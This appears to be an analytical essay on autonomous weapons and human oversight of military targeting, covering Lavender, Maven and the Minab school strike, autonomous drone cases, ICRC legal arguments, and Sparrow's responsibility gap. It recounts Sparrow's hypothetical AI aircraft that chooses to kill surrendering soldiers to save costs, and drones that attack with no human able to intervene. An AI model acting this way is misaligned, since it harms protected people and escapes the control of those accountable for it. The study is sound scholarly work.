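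The error rates were also unrealistic. Advice that is wrong half the time gives people many chances to grow suspicious, while a fielded system may be right for days before it makes a mistake. The aircraft experiments did not test errors of omission either, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Tired reviewers may do even worse. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, people grew more confident in their false alarms as they tired.

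### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The crew may instead have misread the system, since the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. In either case, the system's information was more accurate than the crew's.

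In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, one British and one American, in separate incidents that killed three people. Unlike in the case of Flight 655, an automated decision aid made the initial error, and the established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings made the error less likely to be caught. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking system and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, which makes it hard to say how much the Patriot crews were to blame. A rule to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have protected the crews of these two aircraft.

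### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that helped the army identify suspected militants in Gaza. They reported that officers approved names after about 20 seconds each, from a list of some 37,000 people, perhaps 10% of whom were wrongly included. According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender exists, but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and called the reported figures "baseless in fact". It said such systems aid human analysis and do not replace it.

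Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that officers approved names within seconds were probably wrong. They believe the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision was setting that threshold, and the officer who approved a name was applying a policy. No public record of the approvals exists to settle the matter. The Cove concludes that the army's procedure was either inadequate or too poorly documented to withstand independent review.

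The makeup of the target lists may have been a problem, as well as the speed of review. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* argues that Lavender found foot soldiers more easily than senior commanders, so foot soldiers came to dominate the lists. A reviewer who checked each name perfectly would not have corrected this, because the fault was in the list as a whole.

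### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the US government at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The White House dismissed their report, and the Pentagon has not published its own.

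Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to that database. The New York Times found that planners used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

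Staff entered the site, with its old label, into the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps officers manage targets. US forces reportedly also used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in the campaign. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units. This cut the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site.

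The officials said that some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts can both be true. Nothing published so far shows that Maven misidentified the school, since the false label came from people and was years old. But if staff took the lack of a warning to mean the information was sound, they made an error of omission, even though the software was working as its maker intended. Under US doctrine, analysts, lawyers and commanders all help approve a target, and none of them stopped this strike.

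### Eighty-six seconds per target

This example uses invented numbers to show how pace and accuracy combine. One reviewer who faces 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, has 86 seconds for each. Suppose that 10% of the targets are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those, rejecting 30 wrong targets and approving 70. If the reviewer also approves all 900 correct ones, the share of wrong targets falls only from 10% to about 7%, even though a human has approved every strike.

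| Arrangement over 24 hours | Seconds per target for each reviewer | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 1,000 targets | 86 | 70 |
| One reviewer, 2,000 targets, same catch rate | 43 | 140 |
| Two reviewers of all 1,000 targets, separate evidence | 86 | 49 |
| Two reviewers of all 1,000 targets, same evidence and same mistakes | 86 | 70 |

The estimate in the second row is optimistic, because people with half the time would probably catch fewer errors. In the third row, the second reviewer catches 30% of the 70 targets the first one missed. In the last row, both reviewers look at the same outdated photograph and miss the same things, so the second reviewer catches no additional errors.

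Real staffs divide the work among many people and prepare many targets in advance. The 30% catch rate is also a guess, and a reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would let only 10 through.

### What might help

Some evidence suggests that training helps. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and they responded more to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Brief training might even increase reliance on AI, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most.

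Forced delay requires people to think before they see the machine's answer, or to ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues recommend it because, in one experiment, such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Their own results give reason for caution, since their participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Extra time probably helps only if the reviewer has something to examine.

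In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced the Israeli participants' aversion to the software, and the abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluations. But less aversion is an improvement only when the recommendation deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. It also found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output themselves.

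Independent evidence therefore looks like the most promising remedy, though none of these studies tested it on military targets. The Cove proposes that the legal officer use evidence "independent of the AI" to judge whether a target is lawful, and that a second person approve the riskier strikes. At Minab, a recent satellite image might have been enough to catch the mistake. It is less clear that a civilian-harm review would have done so, according to the Los Angeles Times. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. There is no public figure for how many it misses, and staff who had wrongly assumed that Maven checked for stale data may now check even less themselves.

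A cap on tempo would constrain commanders instead of operators. No experiment has tested such a cap in a targeting staff, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on accounts like those from Minab, where officials said the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. Shereshevsky suggests a related limit, allowing strikes that rely on decision-support software only against high-value targets. He is concerned about mistakes but also about the volume of lawful attacks, since people working without software might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while software could produce fifty a day.

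Capping the daily target list at what the staff can properly check would slow militaries down, and speed is much of the reason they bought the software. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. A commander who sets such a cap gives up part of that gain and has to leave some lawful targets alone.

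## The argument from the law of war and the military case for autonomy

If people often approve wrong targets, it is not obvious why the law should insist on having them there. The usual legal argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack is lawful only if someone has judged its particular circumstances: what the target is at that moment, who is near it and what destroying it would achieve.
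2. Machines cannot make those judgements reliably.
3. Therefore a person must make them.

The conclusion also depends on people judging better than a machine would in the same position, and part of the military case for autonomy is an argument against that assumption.

The ICRC, which has worked out the legal argument in most detail, treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody has a later chance to judge the strike. Under the 1996 CCW rules on mines, several of the duties that govern attacks similarly apply when soldiers lay a mine.

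### Four tests of the premises

Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France, among others, read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it. Both premises seem right here, at least for current machines. Whether a person would do better depends on distance, since the law protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A gun crew shelling a trench from 15 kilometres away can't see anyone surrender. A drone that flies up to the trench with a working camera is arguably closer to an infantry soldier's position, though no person is watching the camera feed.

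A wounded soldier can become protected from attack within seconds. The ICRC's examples include soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. A heat sensor registers each of them as a warm body, just as it does a sniper lying still. Software trained on posture and movement could plausibly do better, and a human pilot watching a grainy picture will sometimes be wrong too. These examples are therefore a stronger argument against simple sensors than against machines in general.

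Better recognition would not help with a civilian bus that carries troops to the front in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, because the bus looks the same on both trips. A pilot who first saw it in the afternoon might not know that its use had changed either. A surveillance crew that had followed the bus all day would know, and so might software connected to the same surveillance. The person who activates a weapon at nine o'clock has a harder task, because they have to judge what the bus will be doing at two.

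Proportionality depends on facts even further from the target. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy a radar so that bombers can pass safely at 3 a.m., and a family lives next door. The ICRC accepts that the commander may count the strike's contribution to the whole air operation. At 2:30 headquarters cancels the raid. Most of the military gain is gone, but the family is still in as much danger, and the weapon's sensors cannot detect the change. A working communications link would let someone call the weapon off.

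Even with perfect information, someone has to decide how much expected harm is excessive, and the law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes the judgements required by the targeting rules as value judgements, which people must make. A commander could make one in advance by forbidding any strike expected to kill a civilian, and software could then apply the limit. The value judgement would still be the commander's, but nobody would reconsider it when circumstances changed.

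### Why the ICRC treats weapons aimed at people differently

Tanks, missiles, warships and military radars are in law military objectives by nature, meaning that their military character does not depend on how they are used. They are also fairly easy to tell from civilian objects. For example, the ICRC says that a weapon set to detect the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit the same model full of fleeing civilians.

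A person's status is even less stable, and can depend on intention. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to help the enemy is a lawful target while taking part, but one who steals for personal gain remains protected, even though the two thefts could look identical. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

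It also invokes the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If an army used large numbers of weapons that attacked people but could not recognise surrender or injury, they might leave no survivors even though no commander had ordered this.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds two practical reasons. Police and security forces might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. Both dangers are real, but cheap piloted drones pose them too, so neither shows that autonomy is the problem.

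States have distinguished between weapons used against people and weapons used against objects before. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines left anti-vehicle mines lawful, and states have banned lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. The distinction is less clear than these precedents suggest, because a tank has a crew. If the crew members open the hatches and raise their hands, a weapon that responds to the shape of the hull will not detect the surrender. This problem does not arise with an incoming missile, which has nobody inside. The ICRC claims only that attacks on military objects carry a significantly lower risk, and it wants humans to supervise the weapons used in those attacks as well.

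### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the evidence is good, while a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop. It does not act out of anger or revenge. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from more sources faster than a person can. It could also record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

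Arkin added that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of forcing new information to fit existing expectations, which he considered a factor in the USS Vincennes' attack on an Iranian airliner. He expected robots to break the law less often than real soldiers do, though not to be perfect. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians.

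If he is right, insisting on human judgement could cost civilian lives. The US government made a related argument in a working paper of 4 November 2026. According to a hostile account in OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국* (2026), the government argued that autonomous functions can reduce civilian harm and that nobody has established a need for new prohibitions.

Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, replies that a human pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment, and doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. But the law does not require mercy towards an enemy who is still fighting, so his objection is more ethical than legal.

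In September 2025, the ICRC reminded the UN Security Council that promoters had presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets (*UN Security Council*). That record is a good reason to distrust promises about new weapons, but it can't show how a particular machine would perform.

A more serious weakness in Arkin's case is that the advantages he describes depend on someone designing the machine for restraint. A lack of anger doesn't help if the target profile includes civilian objects. A lower error rate can also lead to more wrongful attacks if it encourages an army to attack more often. In a hypothetical example, pilots carry out 100 attacks, of which four are wrongful. Autonomous drones halve the error rate to 2%, but the army carries out 300 attacks because it no longer needs a pilot for each one, so six are wrongful.

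### Speed, jamming and risk to troops

A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and first appears 20 kilometres away arrives in less than 30 seconds. A ship's crew may face several at once, and could lose the ship if a person had to approve each shot. According to Boursorama, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC accepts that defences that fire without such approval pose only a limited risk to civilians when used on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures.

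The argument from missile defence does not extend to weapons in general. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's newer interceptor drones can carry out much of an interception by themselves, but an operator still selects the incoming Shahed-type drone and gives the order to engage. The operator has time to choose because these targets are much slower than most missiles. The ICRC also argues that the speed of a weapon does not excuse an army's failure to take precautions. If another weapon would have allowed someone to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the army to use that one.

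Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy in attack. A piloted drone is of little use once it loses its link to the pilot, and satellite navigation often fails in the same places. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the Russian V2U drone, which navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia adopted this method because Ukrainian jamming had disrupted satellite guidance so effectively.

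However, militaries can solve much of the problem by letting a drone finish its attack on a target that an operator has already chosen. They need a drone that selects its own target when no operator can get a usable picture of the target area, as may happen deep behind enemy lines, and in that situation nobody can call the drone off either.

Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that autonomous weapons can reduce risks to personnel and help forces operate where an enemy denies them access, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of the aircraft. Autonomy could also protect those pilots on the ground, because a drone without a radio link does not reveal their location, and one small team could launch many drones.

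### How often do AI-guided drones hit?

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the success rate of Ukrainian drones at 10–20% under manual control and 70–80% with autonomous navigation. Both figures are estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and the higher one is for drones that steer themselves to a target an operator has chosen.

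No measured hit rate for drones that select their own targets appears to be public. According to International Business Times, developers argue that these drones can be more precise than a human pilot, but the article gives no figures. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that experts credit onboard navigation and recognition with making Ukrainian drones much more effective, but it also gives no figures.

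Even a good hit rate would resolve only part of the legal question, because it measures the share of drones that strike what their pilots or software aimed at, whether or not the target was lawful. Drones that hit every bus they were aimed at would have a 100% hit rate even if the buses were carrying children rather than soldiers.

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers about two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of Aero Center, the drone company that supplied the technology. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

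By this account, a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what the company called "Terminator" mode, in which the software searched an area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. They later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the quadcopters had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck (Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*).

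The evidence for this is thin. No recording shows the quadcopters attacking, and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test in person, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. At a busy front, something else could have killed soldiers whose bodies a drone found later. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in showing that the technology works, although it would be strange to advertise it by admitting to a test that government policy seems to forbid. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats the report as important "if true". In August 2026, two months after the story appeared, The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* cited experts who knew of no confirmed case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed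 any deaths.

Even if the account is accurate, it does not show whether the killings were lawful. Enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets, but nobody was watching to see whether one of them was wounded or trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy said everything found in the area would die, which is close to the ICRC's fear about the denial of quarter. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to confirm the target, but Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

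### The Zaporizhzhia gas station

There is much more physical evidence for the Russian strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The strike killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. On 24 August, The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises.

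The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined after attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the US company Nvidia. One module was unencrypted, so investigators could read it. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its module. The company said that it does not sell these modules in Russia but that they are widely available through resellers.

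From this the investigators inferred that an operator had sent the drone to the gas station and that its software then picked out propane tanks there. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. But a drone programmed to hit one particular tank would be just as silent, so the finding that the software chose the target depends on the investigators' reading of the code. The reporters photographed two other drones that were largely intact, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. All the investigators were Ukrainian, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target. Bondar of CSIS nonetheless called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone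 using an autonomous system.

Full autonomy therefore seems likely. The case is weaker evidence about machine judgement, because much of the fault seems to lie with people. Someone chose a gas station as the target, which is a civilian object unless the military is using it, and someone trained the software to look for propane tanks. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly. Flying into the wrong building is a navigation error that a human pilot could also have made, but a pilot with live video might have seen the people sheltering there and turned away.

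### Unreliable machines, or a duty that only people can hold?

The claim that a person must judge can rest on two arguments. The first is that machines judge badly. This argument fails if machines improve enough, and trials could settle much of it. In such a trial, human pilots and autonomous weapons would face the same scenes, including surrendering soldiers, wounded soldiers and civilian vehicles, while an opponent tried to deceive both. No such trial appears to be public.

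The evidence so far is mixed. Machine vision has improved enough to make Arkin's prediction more plausible than it was in 2010. But 24ur reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia now hang slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks to stop drones from recognising them. If this works, soldiers could use similar methods to hide real targets or make civilian objects look like targets. The bus and the cancelled air raid are harder cases for optimists to answer, because the weapon would also need current information from outside.

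The second argument is the ICRC's view that the law addresses people, so the judgement it requires "cannot be delegated to machine processes", however good they are. Similarly, a court could not leave its verdict to software merely because it had a better record than the judges. The relevant evidence is therefore treaty text and the views of states, not how accurate the machines are. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law.

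These texts do not specify when the person has to judge. A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine never assesses the particular truck that sets it off, yet such mines are not generally banned. So existing law seems to let a person decide in advance about a class of targets, at least within limits. Some lawyers accept that the duties fall on people and conclude that existing law is enough, because the commander who launches the weapon remains responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, responds that once jamming has cut a drone's link to its operator, nobody can verify what the drone detected or attacked, even afterwards.

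So the second argument alone does not rule out autonomous weapons. To justify a ban on those aimed at people, the ICRC also needs the factual claim that nobody can judge in advance whether an unknown person will still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. Whether that is true depends partly on what machines can do. If a weapon could be trusted to recognise surrender and injury and hold fire, its user could take that into account before launching it. The ICRC replies that a weapon's technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions.

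State practice gives the ICRC some support. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against military objects, in places without civilians and under human supervision. But they may do this out of caution, and a practice becomes evidence of customary law only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it.

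## The arguments from responsibility and human dignity

Part of the legal case against autonomous weapons depends on what machines fail to recognise, so better machines would weaken it. Two moral arguments would apply even if machines judged well. According to the argument from responsibility, somebody must be answerable for every death in war, but nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. According to the argument from dignity, a machine wrongs the people it kills, even in a lawful attack, because it cannot understand what a life is.

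### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument from responsibility its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face one here, and reasons as follows:

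1. Fighting justly requires that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could neither predict nor control what the system chose.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders influenced the choice but did not determine it.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

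Sparrow argues that respect requires someone to be responsible for deaths in war. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits. Sparrow accepts that nobody is at fault for some accidental deaths in war, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

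Sparrow's claim about machines rests on a demanding idea of punishment. To be punished, a machine would have to suffer in a way that people took seriously enough to feel they owed it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this premise, but most of Sparrow's critics accept it and look for a responsible human instead.

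Sparrow had in mind weapons far more sophisticated than those now in use. He compares existing ones to long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. The officer who orders the firing accepts that risk and is responsible for the result. Sparrow sees a responsibility gap only when a system chooses for its own reasons but is still not a moral agent. He compares such systems to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them but are too young to bear the blame.

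A drone that searches for propane tanks is far from that point. Andreas Matthias's 2004 version is a better basis for an argument against today's drones, because in it the gap arises whenever a machine adapts to its surroundings and its behaviour is therefore not fully predictable. But anyone defending that version has to explain why unpredictability excuses the commander of a drone but not of a howitzer.

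### Can the commander answer for it?

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group in central Africa, abducted children and forced them to kill. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for those killings. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, even if that person is nearly competent. A commander who sent out a nearly autonomous weapon would be negligent in the same way.

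This seems right for a weapon that nobody should have trusted. It does not settle cases where the weapon has passed thorough tests and the commander has taken every reasonable care, because a charge of negligence would then fail.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) responds to the case of the careful commander. He accepts that responsibility requires control and defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if without the order it would not occur in any of them. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another one, or none. But the commander does control the broader outcome that the weapon is on patrol and bombs some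 targets or none, which amounts to controlling the risk.

Himmelreich illustrates this with a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer has no control over which captive dies but is still plainly responsible. A second example involves no bad intention. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but is not necessarily to blame.

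Himmelreich's "some targets or none" covers everything that could happen after launch, so a commander who controls it controls little more than whether to launch. That is enough to make the commander answerable for taking the risk, but not guilty of massacring prisoners, and Himmelreich does not claim otherwise. He has closed Sparrow's gap if a just war requires only that someone be able to explain and justify each use of the weapon, because the commander can do that. If it requires that someone be punishable for each wrongful death, the gap may remain.

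Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, examined a similar difficulty in the law in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Under the traditional doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they fail to prevent a crime they knew or should have known a subordinate was planning, or if they fail to punish the subordinate afterwards. The doctrine is hard to apply to a machine, which does not plan crimes in the legal sense and cannot suffer punishment. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to justify criminal liability. A simpler approach is to treat the machine as a weapon and ask whether launching it was reckless.

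Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone senior sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would answer Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because that person would have volunteered. The arrangement could work for resignations, apologies and compensation. It is less suited to criminal guilt, which people cannot normally take on by agreement, so a court would not convict a general of murder for having signed.

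States can also bear responsibility. A state owes reparation for violations by its armed forces even if no soldier is guilty of a crime, and Heyns suggested emphasizing this more. In principle, victims' families can then claim against the state. But a ministry that pays damages from its budget has less reason to be careful than an officer who might go to prison, and the remedy does not help against non-state armed groups.

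### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

In their most original reply, Simpson and Müller challenge the requirement itself. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard, called its tolerance level. The bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to five tonnes and survive ordinary floods. If it collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere.

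For some products, a single failure is not enough to tell whether they met their standard. Suppose regulators allow an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. Whether a particular patient's hallucinations fall within the limit depends on how many other patients have had them. The company may owe that patient compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling a drug that is valuable overall. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon could be acceptable in the same way, even if it attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred fighters.

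An obvious objection is that bridge users benefit from the bridge, whereas civilians in an enemy country gain nothing from a weapon that spares the attacker's soldiers. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will probably die. A government can choose among policies:

| Policy | Risk of death afterwards | Expected deaths |
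|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Put a minority in more danger | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half the people and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Putting a minority in more danger saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die. Removing the risk for half the people is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy, because the attacker's soldiers escape the risk altogether and the enemy's civilians face less of it than they would from human troops. They therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk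 be as low as technology allows.

The argument is sound within its limits, but its first condition is harder to meet than it looks. The comparison has to cover the whole war, including any extra attacks an army launches because its weapons are more accurate. Someone independent of the army would also have to measure the risk. Simpson and Müller want governments to test and license these weapons much as they do drugs, but nobody can run a controlled trial on civilians in a war zone the way drug regulators can count side effects in trials on volunteers.

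### The wrong lorry

A hypothetical case illustrates the remaining responsibility gap. An army buys a loitering munition that attacks one type of armoured troop carrier. Testers run it past civilian vehicles 500 times, and it attacks three times, an error rate of 0.6%. The ministry allows up to 1%, so it approves the weapon for use in daylight and open country. A captain launches one at noon over a road that is supposedly closed to civilians. It destroys a farmer's water tanker and kills the driver.

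Who can be called to account depends on what investigators find:

| Finding | Who answers | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| The captain really launched it at dusk | The captain | Took a risk outside the approved limits |
| The manufacturer hid failed tests on tankers | The company and the managers involved | Deceived the buyer |
| Officials approved the weapon without testing it on tankers, which are common in the region | The officials | Carried out a negligent review |
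| An intelligence officer knew the road had reopened and told nobody | The intelligence officer | Neglected a duty |
| Everyone followed the rules | The state | Chose to accept errors of up to 1% |

Most of these failures would lead to disciplinary action or a lawsuit. War crimes charges usually require proof of intent or, in some courts, recklessness, and only the captain who ignored the limits comes close to meeting that standard. Lawsuits are uncertain too. Heyns noted that product liability law is largely untested on robots, and that suing from another country would be hard on victims.

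If everyone followed the rules, no individual is to blame, but the death was still statistically predictable. If these munitions pass 1,000 civilian vehicles during the war, officials should expect them to attack about six. They do not know who will be inside, but they accepted that number and can be made to defend it in public. The strike may have been lawful, since the law of war tolerates some honest mistakes, but states sometimes compensate civilians even then. Heyns cites members of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan that made amends for deaths without any recognised violation of the law.

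A human pilot who made the same reasonable mistake would probably not go to prison either, but the pilot could tell investigators what was visible and why it looked like a troop carrier. A loitering munition destroys itself, along with any record it has not transmitted. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether the mistake came from launching at dusk or from a software fault. Heyns therefore suggested requiring recording devices and reviewing the footage after every lethal strike, though jamming may prevent the weapon from sending any footage.

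Having people involved does not guarantee accountability. People approved the strike on the school at Minab, and the Pentagon has still not published its findings. The operator of an automated system may also take the blame for failures that others caused. According to a philosopher's summary published by Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland, the debate has neglected how real militaries assign responsibility, including the incentives commanders face. So the responsibility argument supports rules on testing, record-keeping and named approvals more clearly than it supports a ban.

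### The argument from dignity

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) argues that people have a duty not to delegate the power to start using lethal force to a machine. A human must first determine that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". He compares this with due process in court. He argues that the rules of war need interpretation, and that a person whose life is at stake is owed a considered decision by someone who can weigh the evidence. Taken literally, "each and every case" would also forbid anti-vehicle mines.

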